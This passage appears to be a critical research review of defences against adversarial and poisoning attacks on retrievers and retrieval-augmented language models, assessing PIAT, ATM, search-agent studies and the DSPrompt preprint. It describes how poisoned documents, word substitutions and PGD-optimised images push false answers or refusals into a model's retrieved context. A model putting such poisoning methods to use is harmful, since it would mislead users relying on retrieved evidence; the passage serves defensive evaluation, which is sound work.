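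One of the ten test attacks exposes this bunching by trying to make the encoder produce similar vectors for two arbitrary images. It reached a cosine similarity of 0.97 on CUB, compared with 0.75 against Zhou and Patel's encoder and 0.47 against the 2021 defence. Tian and colleagues leave this attack out of their robustness score because they consider a cosine measure unsuitable for encoders trained with Euclidean distance. But for vectors of length 1, $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$, so both measures rank images identically. They also leave out a measure of how far an attack moves a vector. This omission is better justified, because every movement looks small in a bunched space.

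Their new score divides recall under attack by recall on unaltered images. This makes models with different starting points easier to compare, but it can hide collapse. Zhou and Patel's collapsed model had a recall of 0.8% on unaltered images and 1.2% under one of the attacks, which would give it a score of 150% on that attack. Developers can avoid missing a collapse by tracking the average distance between unrelated images and the recall on unaltered queries throughout training.

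## Text ranking: attackers that substitute words or write documents

Unlike an attacker who adjusts pixels, a text attacker has to replace whole words, and researchers usually also require the altered document to keep its meaning and read naturally. Searching for suitable replacements is slow, so developers trained most of the text rankers below on attacks they had prepared in advance.

### Searching over words or over vectors

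Suppose an attacker may replace up to 20 words of a 60-word passage, and each word has five synonyms. That allows about $4 \times 10^{29}$ versions, far too many to try. The gradient helps less than it does with pixels, because it predicts the effect of a very small change, and a synonym's vector can be some distance from the original word's. Huang and colleagues criticise word substitution as inefficient and add that repeated substitutions can damage the grammar enough for a simple perplexity filter to catch the document. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability.

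An attacker can avoid the search by shifting the vectors that represent the words, as FGSM shifts pixels. Park and Chang explain why a small shift can have a large effect. If a model computes $w \cdot x$ from an input vector $x$, a shift $\eta$ changes the result by $w \cdot \eta$, and FGSM chooses the signs in $\eta$ so that the effects add up. With 768 numbers per vector, weights of average size 0.05 and a shift of 0.01 in each number, the result changes by 0.38. Finding the shift takes one extra gradient computation, so training against this online attacker on every batch takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training.

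Lupart and Clinchant (2023), in *A Study on FGSM Adversarial Training for Neural Retrieval*, trained both dense and sparse retrievers this way. Sparse retrievers represent a text by weights on individual words. FGSM training improved results on data like the training data, on unfamiliar collections and on queries with typing errors. These gains in relevance and in tolerance of accidental errors don't establish resistance to someone who optimises a document.

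The shifted vectors usually don't belong to any word, and the nearest real synonym may lie outside the attacker's budget. A model could therefore resist every small shift and still change its ranking when an attacker swaps a word. Turning vectors back into text is also difficult. Huang and colleagues note that decoding a slightly shifted document vector can change many words and make the text ungrammatical.

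*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) includes a small test with real documents. The researchers made 7,000 adversarial documents offline, one for each of 7,000 relevant passages, and fine-tuned the dense retriever SimLM with these documents as negatives. The rate at which their attack reached first place fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, which would take a 50% rate to about 46%. Ranking quality on unaltered documents rose by 0.002. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and the training set was small, but the result gives little reason to expect much from training on a single batch of adversarial documents made in advance.

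### Splitting the ranking error in two

*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the most developed defence against word substitution, a training method for rerankers called PIAT. The paper first separates ordinary ranking mistakes from vulnerability to attack.

Let $\pi_f(q,d)$ be the position that the model gives document $d$ for query $q$, and $\pi_y(q,d)$ its correct position. The natural ranking error is the share of documents in the wrong position when nobody attacks:

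$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}_d\, \mathbb{1}\{\pi_f(q,d) \neq \pi_y(q,d)\}$$

The boundary ranking error is the share of documents that are in the correct position but that an attacker could move up. If $\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)$ contains every version of $d$ in which synonyms replace at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the words, this is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} = \mathbb{E}_d\, \mathbb{1}\{\pi_f(q,d) = \pi_y(q,d) \text{ and } \pi_f(q,d') < \pi_y(q,d) \text{ for some } d' \in \mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)\}$$

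The robust ranking error is the sum of the natural error, which is the share of documents in the wrong position, and the share that are in the right position but that an attacker could promote. If 30 of 100 documents are in the wrong position, and an attacker could promote 40 of the other 70, the robust error is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. Ordinary training lowers only the natural error, so an accurate ranker can still be easy to manipulate.

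A trainer can't measure the boundary error directly, because nobody knows the correct position of most documents. Liu and colleagues prove that it is no larger than the share of documents that some permitted substitution would move at all:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}_d \max_{d' \in \mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_f(q,d') \neq \pi_f(q,d)\}$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only the model's own rankings, so training can use unlabelled documents to reduce it. The paper also claims that the bound exceeds the boundary error by no more than the natural error. This doesn't hold in general, because a correctly ranked document that substitutions can push down but not up counts towards the bound but not towards the boundary error. The training method doesn't depend on this claim.

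### The regularised loss

PIAT minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The natural loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}$ has the same form as InfoNCE and uses labelled documents. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ compares the model's ranking of the candidates before and after an attack on some of them. PIAT trains the model to give each attacked document the same rank as the original, whereas ordinary adversarial training only adds the attacked documents to the training data.

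Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the adversarial loss. One measures the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the documents before and after the attack. The other two, adapted from the ranking methods ListNet and ListMLE, use the probability of a whole ordering. In the ListMLE version, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the attacked scores give to the original order. This is the probability of drawing the documents in that order when the first is drawn by a softmax over all the scores, the second by a softmax over the remaining ones, and so on.

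Suppose three documents score 2, 1 and 0, and an attack raises the third document's score to 3. The ListMLE loss rises from 0.72 to 3.53, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues expected the KL version to be too lenient when a single document jumps from the bottom to the top and the others move down only one place.

The KL version also has a trivial solution, similar to the collapse in image retrieval, because a model that gives every document the same score has zero divergence. The natural loss discourages this solution, since such a model can't separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

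### PIAT's attacker is static

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called PRADA. Working on a substitute model, the attacker uses the size of the gradient to find the most important words in a document, then runs PGD on their vectors. The shifted vectors serve only as a guide for choosing nearby synonyms, which replace the original words one by one.

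To save time, Liu and colleagues generated attacks for only 100,000 training queries. For each query, they sampled 10 candidates that weren't labelled relevant and replaced up to 20 words in each, producing about a million attacked documents. They generated these before training and don't describe refreshing them as the ranker changed, so PIAT has a static attacker by the definitions used here.

For the test, they attacked nine documents for each of 1,000 other queries, one from each block of ten ranks from 11 to 100. The table gives results for a BERT-based reranker. Attack success is the share of attacked documents that rise by any amount.

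| Training | MRR, unaltered lists | MRR, attacked lists | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonym replacement | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, KL | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2% |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training loses some accuracy on unaltered lists to gain robustness. PIAT improves both, including for two other neural rerankers. With the ListNet version, attack success fell from 90.3% to 35.0% for PROP, a stronger pretrained model, and from 95.1% to 48.3% for ConvKNRM, an older model. Liu and colleagues still found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when they varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8. Settings that strongly favoured one badly hurt the other and brought little improvement in the one they favoured.

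More than a third of the attacked documents still rose in the ranking under the best version. Many may have risen only a place or two, since the measure counts any rise and the average displacement across the list also fell sharply. MRR in attacked lists is more informative for users, and by that measure the attack's damage dropped from 0.061 to 0.016.

Liu and colleagues tested with the same attack they used in training and leave unseen attacks to future work, so their experiments can't rule out overfitting to that attack. They also don't say whether they recomputed the test attacks against each defended ranker. If they reused attacks computed against the original model, the results would overstate the protection against an adaptive attacker.

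Certified defences avoid some of this uncertainty by guaranteeing a result for every substitution within a limit, whichever search the attacker uses. Liu and colleagues included one, CertDR, which protects the top-k. CertDR reduced the BERT ranker's MRR on unaltered lists to 0.320, about what the undefended ranker scored under attack. *RobustMask* (2025) seeks a similar certificate by masking words at random and assumes that the defender doesn't know how the attacker chooses substitutions. Its threat model covers changes to a limited number of words, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to a newly written document.

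### Unseen types of attack

Chen and colleagues measured how well a defence trained on one kind of text attack works against others. The defence is a classifier that tries to discard attacked documents before they reach the ranker. Besides PRADA, they used PAT, which adds a few trigger words at the start of a document, and IDEM, which uses a language model to write sentences connecting the document to the query. The training set held about 144,000 attacked documents, each paired with its original. Half the test documents were unaltered, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The rows show the attack used to train a RoBERTa classifier, and the columns show its accuracy on each attack.

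| Training attack | PRADA | PAT | IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The classifier trained on PRADA detected fewer than one in 200 of PAT's documents and none of IDEM's. Transfer was best from IDEM to PAT, where a BERT classifier that also took the query as input reached 72.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that IDEM and PAT are similar attacks.

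Different attacks seem to leave different traces in the text. A perplexity filter did best on PRADA, and a filter for keyword spam did best on IDEM. A grammar classifier that was never trained on attacked documents reached about 80% accuracy on PRADA and PAT but only 58% on IDEM. Its overall accuracy was 73%, higher than that of any classifier trained only on PRADA or only on PAT.

The detectors scored almost perfectly on known attacks but did worse on a different one, which is a reason for caution about PIAT's evaluation. A ranker trained on one attack might generalise better than a detector, though.

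Chen and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers improved the final ranking. Three attacked documents per query lowered MRR from 0.392 to 0.360, and removing the documents that the RoBERTa classifier flagged raised it to 0.385. A version that also took the query as input was more accurate on single documents (99.4% against 98.0%), but it lowered MRR to 0.356, worse than no defence. Attacked documents look relevant to the query, so this version partly learned to flag relevance. It discarded 0.10 relevant documents per query, compared with 0.02 for the classifier without the query. This is good evidence that a defender can remove useful documents because they resemble poisons. A retriever trained with poisons as negatives could make the same mistake, since it always takes the query as input.

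### Model size and training data

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models and more data would help. They trained dense retrievers with 0.5 million to 82 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 labelled examples. They measured robustness as the average of the loss under word substitution and the loss on unfamiliar collections.

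Without adversarial training, the loss under attack varied too erratically with size to follow a clear trend. Adversarial training with a method that, like PIAT, targets the boundary error reduced the loss at every size tested, and the trend became smooth. They fitted it with

$$L(n) = \left(\frac{A}{n}\right)^{\mu} + \delta$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters or training examples and $\delta$ is the loss that remains however large $n$ becomes. A larger exponent $\mu$ means that the rest of the loss falls faster as $n$ grows.

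Their main conclusion is that robustness depends more on data, while accuracy on ordinary queries depends more on model size. For attacks, the fits for adversarially trained models don't clearly support this. The exponent for model size is 1.14 for loss under attack and 0.87 for ordinary loss, the opposite of what the conclusion implies. The exponent for data is 0.80 for loss under attack and 0.87 for ordinary loss. The conclusion may therefore apply mainly to unfamiliar collections. They also estimate that improving both the robustness and the ordinary accuracy of a current seven-billion-parameter retriever by 10% would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data, but this extrapolates to models more than 2,000 times as large as any they trained.

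In the scaling study, adversarial training gave the best robustness of the four strategies compared, but poor accuracy on ordinary queries. PIAT had improved accuracy slightly. Unlike PIAT, the scaling study held the total amount of data constant, so adversarial examples replaced a quarter or half of the ordinary ones. Having fewer ordinary examples could explain some of the apparent trade-off.

Their remedy, Pareto training, changes the weight $\omega$ on the robustness loss $\ell_R$ after each update, leaving $1-\omega$ for the ordinary loss $\ell_E$:

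$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - 0.1\left(\frac{\ell_E}{\ell_R} - \frac{1}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The weight $\omega$ always stays between 0 and 1. With a starting weight $\omega_0$ of 0.5, the rule's target is an ordinary loss twice the robustness loss. If the ratio rises to 3, $\omega$ drops by 0.1 and training puts more weight on ordinary queries. Pareto training came close to the best combinations of accuracy and robustness estimated for a given model and dataset. However, it is a method for balancing two goals, and its robustness tests again used word substitution as the attack.

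### ATM: a language model writes the attacks

An attacker that writes whole documents with a language model avoids the slow search over words. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains such an attacker against the language model that writes the answers in a RAG system. As in CARL, this model is the defender, and the ranker stays the same.

One round goes as follows.

1. The attacker reads the question and a retrieved document, and writes several documents that resemble it but contain false information.
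2. The trainer gives each one to the generator and computes the perplexity of the correct answer. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.2 and the perplexity is 5.
3. The fabrications with the highest and lowest perplexity form a pair. The attacker trains by direct preference optimisation, which makes the more misleading text more probable relative to the other.
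4. The attacker adds fabrications to the retrieved documents and shuffles the list.
5. The generator trains to give the correct answer from the attacked list. A second term, with weight $\alpha$, penalises the KL divergence between its answer probabilities for the original and attacked lists.

As in IRGAN, training requires no gradient through the attacker's discrete choices. The penalty in step 5 serves the same purpose as PIAT's adversarial loss, but it applies to answers instead of rankings. ATM's attacker adapts to the generator once per round, so it is an online attacker that updates in large blocks.

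Zhu and colleagues tested each version on lists of five retrieved and five fabricated documents. A different model, Mixtral-8×7B, wrote the fabrications unless the table names another. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. "Start" is the generator after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.3 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
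| TriviaQA | 57.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| WebQuestions | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| PopQA (not used in training) | 34.1 | 42.1 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 70B fabrications | 41.4 | 43.7 | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| Natural Questions, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 46.3 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 41.7 |

The generator improved against fabrications from two models it had not trained against, which is better evidence of transfer than PIAT provides. But neither model had adapted to the finished generator, so an attacker that did might succeed more often.

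Zhu and colleagues say that performance converges within three rounds, but the scores on PopQA rose by eight points, fell by more than four and rose again, so three rounds are too few to tell whether it does. With the penalty at its default weight of 0.2, the Natural Questions score peaked in round 2, but at 0.5 it fell in every round and ended below the starting score. With no penalty, it never rose above 48.1, so training on new fabrications alone contributed little on this dataset.

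The attacker did become stronger. The generator's loss on its fabrications rose over the rounds while accuracy on the fixed test lists generally improved, which is a reason to keep a fixed test when both sides are learning. After one round, F1, another accuracy measure, was 58.9 with the full attack, 54.4 without fabrications and 56.7 without shuffling. These ablations don't freeze the attacker, so they can't separate the benefit of retraining it from the benefit of using fabrications at all.

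### Search agents and a changing pool of attacks

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied search agents, which are language models that run several searches and combine what they find. Their attacker keeps a pool of up to ten written strategies for making false documents and revises the pool based on what succeeds. The agent is the defender, and its instructions describe the known strategies. Neither the agent's weights nor the ranker changes.

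The experiments covered five agents and three sets of questions over three rounds. An attack counted as successful if the agent accepted the false document as evidence or gave up because the sources conflicted. Four of the five agents mostly failed by giving up. Averaged over all combinations, the attack success rate was 64% to 75% before each defence update and 60% to 65% afterwards. When the attacker revised its pool again, the rate recovered by 2.4 points in the second round and 4.7 in the third. Against one attack that didn't evolve, the same kind of warning cut the success rate from 56% to 38%.

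The recoveries look like one side adapting to the other's last move, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the two would cycle. The attacker also needed a rule to keep its strategies varied. Without it, the average similarity between strategies was 0.58 instead of 0.27, a loss of variety like the one Tava found in trained attackers.

Both this study and ATM put false documents directly into the list of results. The experiments therefore measure how a reader of the top-k results handles these documents, but do not test whether a hardened ranker would have kept them out.

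## DSPrompt: an online attacker against an image-and-text retriever

DSPrompt, described in an August 2026 preprint by Liu, Lai and colleagues, hardens the retriever, whereas ATM and the search-agent study tried to harden the model that reads the results. At every training step, DSPrompt's attacker makes new poisons against the current encoder. Each document consists of an image and a text, so the attacker can mostly change pixels with PGD and skip the slow search over words.

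Liu, Lai and colleagues claim that fresh poisons keep the defence from overfitting to one attack pattern. They also claim that the defence generalises to attacks unseen in training and preserves the ranking and diversity of genuine results. No other group appears to have tested these claims yet.

### Trainable prompts in a frozen retriever

The retriever is OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP. DSPrompt leaves all its weights unchanged and trains added soft prompts instead. A CLIP encoder processes a sequence of vectors, one for each word piece or image patch. A soft prompt is an extra vector in that sequence that doesn't correspond to any word or patch, and training adjusts its numbers directly. The network uses it when computing the other vectors, so a few soft prompts can change the encoder's output.

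Researchers first developed soft prompts for language models and later adapted them to image classification with CLIP. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Prompt tuning replaces the hand-written words with learned vectors, and adversarial prompt tuning learns those vectors on attacked images, as *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) explains. In *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) put prompts in both of CLIP's encoders and warned that prompts can overfit to the attacked training images even though CLIP's weights stay frozen.

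DSPrompt also inserts prompts at every layer of both encoders. Each layer gets one prompt in the first third of the encoder, two in the middle third, and four in the last third. A 12-layer encoder with 768-dimensional vectors therefore gets 28 prompts, which contain 21,504 trainable parameters. The prompts add less than 1% to the retriever's parameters. After training, the operator encodes the collection once with the prompts in place, and search works as before.

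### How the attacker builds a poison

For each training query, the attacker makes two poisons, and it chooses the text of each before touching the image.

1. The attacker picks one of two recipes at random. One combines a caption borrowed from an unrelated document with a refusal such as "Sorry, I don't know". The other combines the query itself, a false answer and a description that supports the false answer.
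2. It fills in every template for that recipe, 4 for the first and 22 for the second.
3. It pairs each finished text with an unaltered base image and keeps the text that the current retriever scores highest for the query.
4. With the text fixed, it runs 20 PGD steps of 0.005 on the image, within a budget of 0.05 per pixel, to raise the similarity of the whole document to the query.

A language model writes the false answers and descriptions in advance. One training question asks what type of trashcan stands outside a theatre. The correct answer is plastic, but the language model wrote a false answer, metal, and a caption about a stylish metal trashcan.

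The attacker's choice of text is a much narrower search than PGD, though Liu, Lai and colleagues call it PGD's discrete counterpart. The attacker reuses the stored answer and description for each query and can change only the template around them, so its texts come from a small fixed stock, even though its images are new at every step. *VerTox*'s generator, by contrast, can write any text.

Training makes 40 passes over 5,000 queries in batches of 32. The attacker therefore builds 400,000 poisons and takes 8 million image steps, while the defender makes about 6,300 updates.

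### The defender's loss

The defender minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}$$

The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is InfoNCE with the poisons among the negatives and a temperature of 0.07. In one of the preprint's examples, a query about who founded a building has a similarity of about 0.80 to genuine documents and 0.97 to a poison. With one document of each kind, the loss is

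$$\log\big(1 + e^{(0.97-0.80)/0.07}\big) = 2.51$$

and the genuine document's share of the softmax is only 8%. After training, the average similarities on Places365, a dataset of photographs of places, were 0.64 for genuine documents and 0.53 for poisons. A pair with those values has a loss of 0.19, and the genuine document's share is 83%. The two pairs come from different data, so the drop from 2.51 to 0.19 illustrates the loss and does not measure progress. On Places365 itself, the undefended averages were 0.67 for genuine documents and 0.68 for poisons, which gives a starting loss of 0.77.

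In CLIP-style training, a symmetric term such as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}$ also trains the model to pick out each document's own query.

The clean anchor $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}$ is meant to preserve the relevance of genuine documents. The contrastive term can't do this alone because it depends only on differences between scores. A genuine document's score could fall from 0.80 to 0.30 without raising the loss if the poison's score fell by the same amount. The anchor also discourages embedding collapse, which can lower the contrastive loss. With two poisons as the only negatives, an encoder that scores every document the same has a contrastive loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10, whereas two poisons at 0.97 against a genuine document at 0.80 give 3.16.

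DSPrompt's ablations vary the position and number of the prompts but not the terms of the loss, so the best evidence for an anchor comes from Yang and colleagues. They trained CLIP prompts to recognise car models from 16 photographs of each and tried several losses. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Training loss | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on clean images only | 75.0 | 8.5 |
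| Labels on attacked images only | 44.4 | 36.7 |
| Clean labels, plus agreement with the model's own clean predictions | 73.9 | 33.2 |
| Clean labels, plus agreement with frozen CLIP's clean predictions | 75.7 | 29.4 |
| Clean labels, plus both kinds of agreement | 76.1 | 35.7 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training only on attacked images lowered ordinary accuracy by 31 points. Training the model to agree with the frozen model preserved that accuracy but gave less robustness than training it to agree with its own clean predictions. Combining the two did almost as well on attacked images as the best single loss. These results come from one dataset and a classification task. They support DSPrompt's decision to tie the new encoder to the old one, but not the particular weight it uses.

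### Results on three attacks

Liu, Lai and colleagues measure security with the poison retrieval rate, which is the share of queries with at least one poison in the top-k, and the attack success rate, which is the share of queries for which the language model gives the attacker's answer. They also measure retrieval fidelity, which compares the defended top-k with the original encoder's, and task fidelity, which is the share of answers that match those the same language model produces when given poison-free documents.

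On Places365, a poison ranked first for 82.30% of queries without the defence and 6.71% with it. Attack success fell from 81.15% to 6.66%, and task fidelity rose from 17.70% to 93.18%. Attack success is close to the poison retrieval rate because the language model usually repeats the attacker's answer when a poison is retrieved, so all the protection comes from the retrieval step.

The table shows the defended system under three attacks. WebQA and InfoSeek are sets of questions that need both images and text.

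| Dataset | Attack | Attack success | Retrieval fidelity | Task fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | Class-targeted | 6.66% | about 99% | 93.18% |
| WebQA | Global | 0.64% | 69.54% | 80.21% |
| InfoSeek | Clean-label | 12% | 92.88% | 70% |

According to the preprint, DSPrompt reduces poison retrieval to single digits on all its benchmarks, but the rate on InfoSeek is 18%. The InfoSeek experiment is also small, with 50 tasks and five copies of a poison for each. If each task supplies one query, the 18% retrieval rate is nine retrievals, and the 12% attack success rate is six successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 24%.

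On Places365, first-place retrieval with the defence stayed at 6.71% when the attacker used ten poisons instead of one. Liu, Lai and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust to dense clusters of poisons. But the rate also barely changed without the defence, from 82.30% to 82.33%, so the extra poisons apparently succeeded on the same queries as the first. Ten poisons that differ more from each other would be a harder test.

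The defence also worked with another retriever, SigLIP, and with two language models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL. Liu, Lai and colleagues see this as a sign that the mechanism doesn't depend on the retriever, though SigLIP and CLIP are similar, as both are trained to match images with text.

A shorter trial compared three arrangements of the prompts after 13 passes. Poisons ranked first for 67% of queries without the defence, 14% with the schedule of one, two and four prompts, 17% with two prompts in every layer and 16% with the schedule reversed. All ten queries in a category face the same class-level attack, so the effective sample is closer to 365 categories than to 3,650 queries, and the gaps of two or three points between arrangements could be chance. According to the preprint, the chosen schedule also better preserves clean retrieval, but its retrieval fidelity of 99.34% was the lowest of the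 three, though by only a few hundredths of a point.

### How unfamiliar the unseen attacks were

According to the preprint, only the class-targeted attack resembles those the defender was trained against, and the global and clean-label attacks are unseen. The settings suggest a different division between seen and unseen attacks.

| | Training attacker | Class-targeted | Clean-label | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
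| Image moves towards | one query | the centre of a class | one query | many queries at once |
| Starting image | genuine | genuine | genuine | random noise |
| Budget per pixel | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.063 | none |
| PGD steps | 20 | 100 | 300 | 500 |

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the class-targeted attack, which extends a poison's effect from one query to a whole class, such as every photograph of one kind of place. The clean-label attack instead raises the poison's similarity to a single query, as DSPrompt's training attacker does. The main difference is that the clean-label attack takes 15 times as many steps within a slightly larger budget. The InfoSeek result therefore measures resistance to a stronger version of the training attack more than it measures transfer.

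The global attack from *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues) is less familiar. It optimises one image from random noise so that many queries retrieve it, limited only by the valid range of pixel values. Its success rate of 0.64% is good evidence that the defence transfers to a new objective and starting point, but the attack still uses gradients to exploit meaningless pixel patterns, like the other two.

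*Vis-Poison* (2026) makes poisons by editing a local part of a genuine image, which leaves most of its content intact. The attacker had no access to the models, but in collections of 30,000 images, retrievers that place images and text in a shared space returned the poisons for 67% to 84% of queries on one dataset and 71% to 88% on another. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) alters only the text attached to an image. DSPrompt's evaluation includes neither kind of attack. Both rely less on oversensitivity to pixels than PGD does, so training against PGD seems less likely to stop them. DSPrompt's attacker does vary its text, so training against it may help against poisoned metadata.

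### Poisons made for the encoder before the defence

Liu, Lai and colleagues tested with poisons generated under each attack's original protocol, and they don't say that they optimised any of them again through the trained prompts. The tests therefore seem to represent an attacker who knows the public CLIP weights but not the defence. The earlier *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) makes the same assumption explicitly, giving its attacker full knowledge of CLIP's encoders but no knowledge of the prompt tuning.

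The preprint reports using the stronger, adaptive form of the class-targeted attack, but this form adapts to a rival defence called RoCLIP. RoCLIP pairs each retrieved image with the most similar text in the database, which separates a poisoned image from its text. The attacker responds by making the poison's own text the closest match to its image. Any comparison between RoCLIP and DSPrompt is therefore uneven, because only RoCLIP faces an attack designed to defeat it.

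Without an adaptive attack on DSPrompt, it is also uncertain why it succeeded. Li and colleagues' poisons almost never transferred from one text retriever to another. Soft prompts turn CLIP into a slightly different encoder, and perhaps any such change would spoil poisons prepared for the original. On Places365, poisons dropped by 0.15 on average and genuine documents by 0.03, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a learned defence.

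As a control, the developers could train the same number of prompts on genuine documents only and test them on the same poisons. If attack success also fell to single digits, the online attacker would explain little of the improvement. They could also run PGD through the finished prompts, with several random starts and as many steps as the original attacks use. Training already includes a weak version of this test, since the attacker optimises against the current prompts at every step. Reporting how often the attacker's last batch of poisons reached the top-k would take almost no extra work.

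### Online training without a static comparison

Liu, Lai and colleagues don't compare their online attacker with a static one. A fair comparison needs at least two static attackers, because an online attacker makes more poisons and also optimises them against the current defender. The first static attacker could make two poisons per query once, for a total of 10,000, whereas the online attacker makes 400,000. The second could make 400,000 poisons, all optimised against the original CLIP. If the second worked as well as the online attacker, the benefit would come from the number and variety of poisons rather than from updating them as the defender changes.

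The paper doesn't show training curves either. Poisons ranked first for 14% of queries at the end of the 13-pass trial and for 6.71% at the end of the 40-pass run. The undefended rates were 67% and 82% respectively, so the two experiments differ in more than length, and the lower final rate may not reflect steady improvement.

Two features of the setup suggest that the image side of the game should be stable, though they don't show that training settled. The defender takes one small step per batch, and the attacker searches afresh each time. Under the same arrangement, the $|x|$ game stayed close to its solution and Balcan and colleagues' linear classifiers kept their robustness. The frozen weights also limit how much the encoder can change.

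Cycling seems more likely on the text side, where the attacker always picks, from a short list of templates, the one that the current encoder scores highest. If the defender learns to demote that wording but becomes weaker against another, the attacker will switch and may later switch back, as ANCE's hard negatives swung between pages about dogs and pages about rabbits. Recording which template the attacker picks in each pass would show whether this happens.

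### What the fidelity score can't detect

The preprint claims to preserve the diversity of genuine evidence but never measures it. Its retrieval fidelity score, which it calls Semantic Utility Fidelity, is an average over queries of the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{d \in R_{\text{def}}(q)} \cos\big(\Phi_0(q), \Phi_0(d)\big)}{\sum_{d \in R_{\text{raw}}(q)} \cos\big(\Phi_0(q), \Phi_0(d)\big)}$$

Here $R_{\text{def}}$ is the top-k with the defence, $R_{\text{raw}}$ is the top-k without it, and $\Phi_0$ is the original encoder. The score depends only on how similar each document is to the query, not on how similar the documents are to each other. Suppose the original encoder returns three different pages with similarities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the defended one returns three near-copies of a single page at 0.78, 0.77 and 0.77. The score is $2.32/2.37 = 0.98$, although the user has lost two of the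 three sources. A measure of variety within each list would detect this. The score also stays the same if the defence reverses the order of the results, so it does not directly measure ranking.

Even a score in the eighties may mean very little. Before the defence, the clean Places365 documents had an average similarity of 0.67 to a query. If the best three documents for a query averaged 0.80, three documents of average similarity would score 84%.

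The low score on WebQA may instead result from the score's definition, which doesn't specify whether the undefended top-k comes from a collection with or without poisons. If the collection contains poisons, removing them lowers the score, because they have unusually high similarities. With three poisons at 0.97 in the undefended list and genuine documents averaging 0.67 in the defended one, a perfect defence would score 0.69, close to the reported 69.54%. RoCLIP's 74.70% on the same test would then be low for the same reason. It is also possible that the prompts did push relevant documents out of the results. Computing the score on a collection without poisons would show which explanation is right.

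### Answers that are neither the attacker's nor right

Users can still get wrong answers when the attack success rate is low. With the defense, 0.64% of answers on WebQA were the attacker's and 80.21% matched the reference, so at least 19% were neither. On InfoSeek, at least 18% were neither. Some of these may be correct answers in different words, and others may be new errors.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose separating such cases by running each query four times: with and without poisons, each with and without the defence, keeping everything else fixed. They then count both the attacks that the defence prevented and the queries where the attacker's answer appeared only after the defence was switched on.

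They tried this on TrustRAG, a defence that filters the retrieved documents and resolves conflicts between them. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one poison each, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of responses and confirmed that TrustRAG had prevented a successful attack in 16 of the first 20 cases but had caused one in only 6 of the other 20. In the remaining 14, the response mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. A language model that judged whether each response endorsed the false answer counted 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The defence therefore looks useless if every mention of the false answer counts as a successful attack, but strong if only endorsements count.

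DSPrompt's evaluation covers three of the four conditions. Its reference answers come from an undefended system with no attack, and it doesn't report how the defended system answers with no attack. Those results would show whether the prompts themselves cause some of the lost answers on WebQA and InfoSeek.

Scoring is a particular problem on Places365, where the attacker wants the system to answer "I don't know". DSPrompt's instructions tell the language model to reply "insufficient context" when no document is relevant. Both replies leave the user without an answer, but only "I don't know" matches the attacker's target.

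### Runtime

A query took 6.67 seconds on average with DSPrompt, 1.85 times the 3.60 seconds it took without it. RoCLIP took 11.06 seconds. Liu, Lai and colleagues attribute DSPrompt's increase to the prompted encoder, but elsewhere they say retrieval requires the same computation as ordinary dense retrieval. If the document vectors are already in the index, only the query has to pass through the encoder, and a few extra vectors per layer should add far less than three seconds. The measured run may therefore include work that a deployed system would do in advance, such as encoding documents.

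### A defence that needs no training

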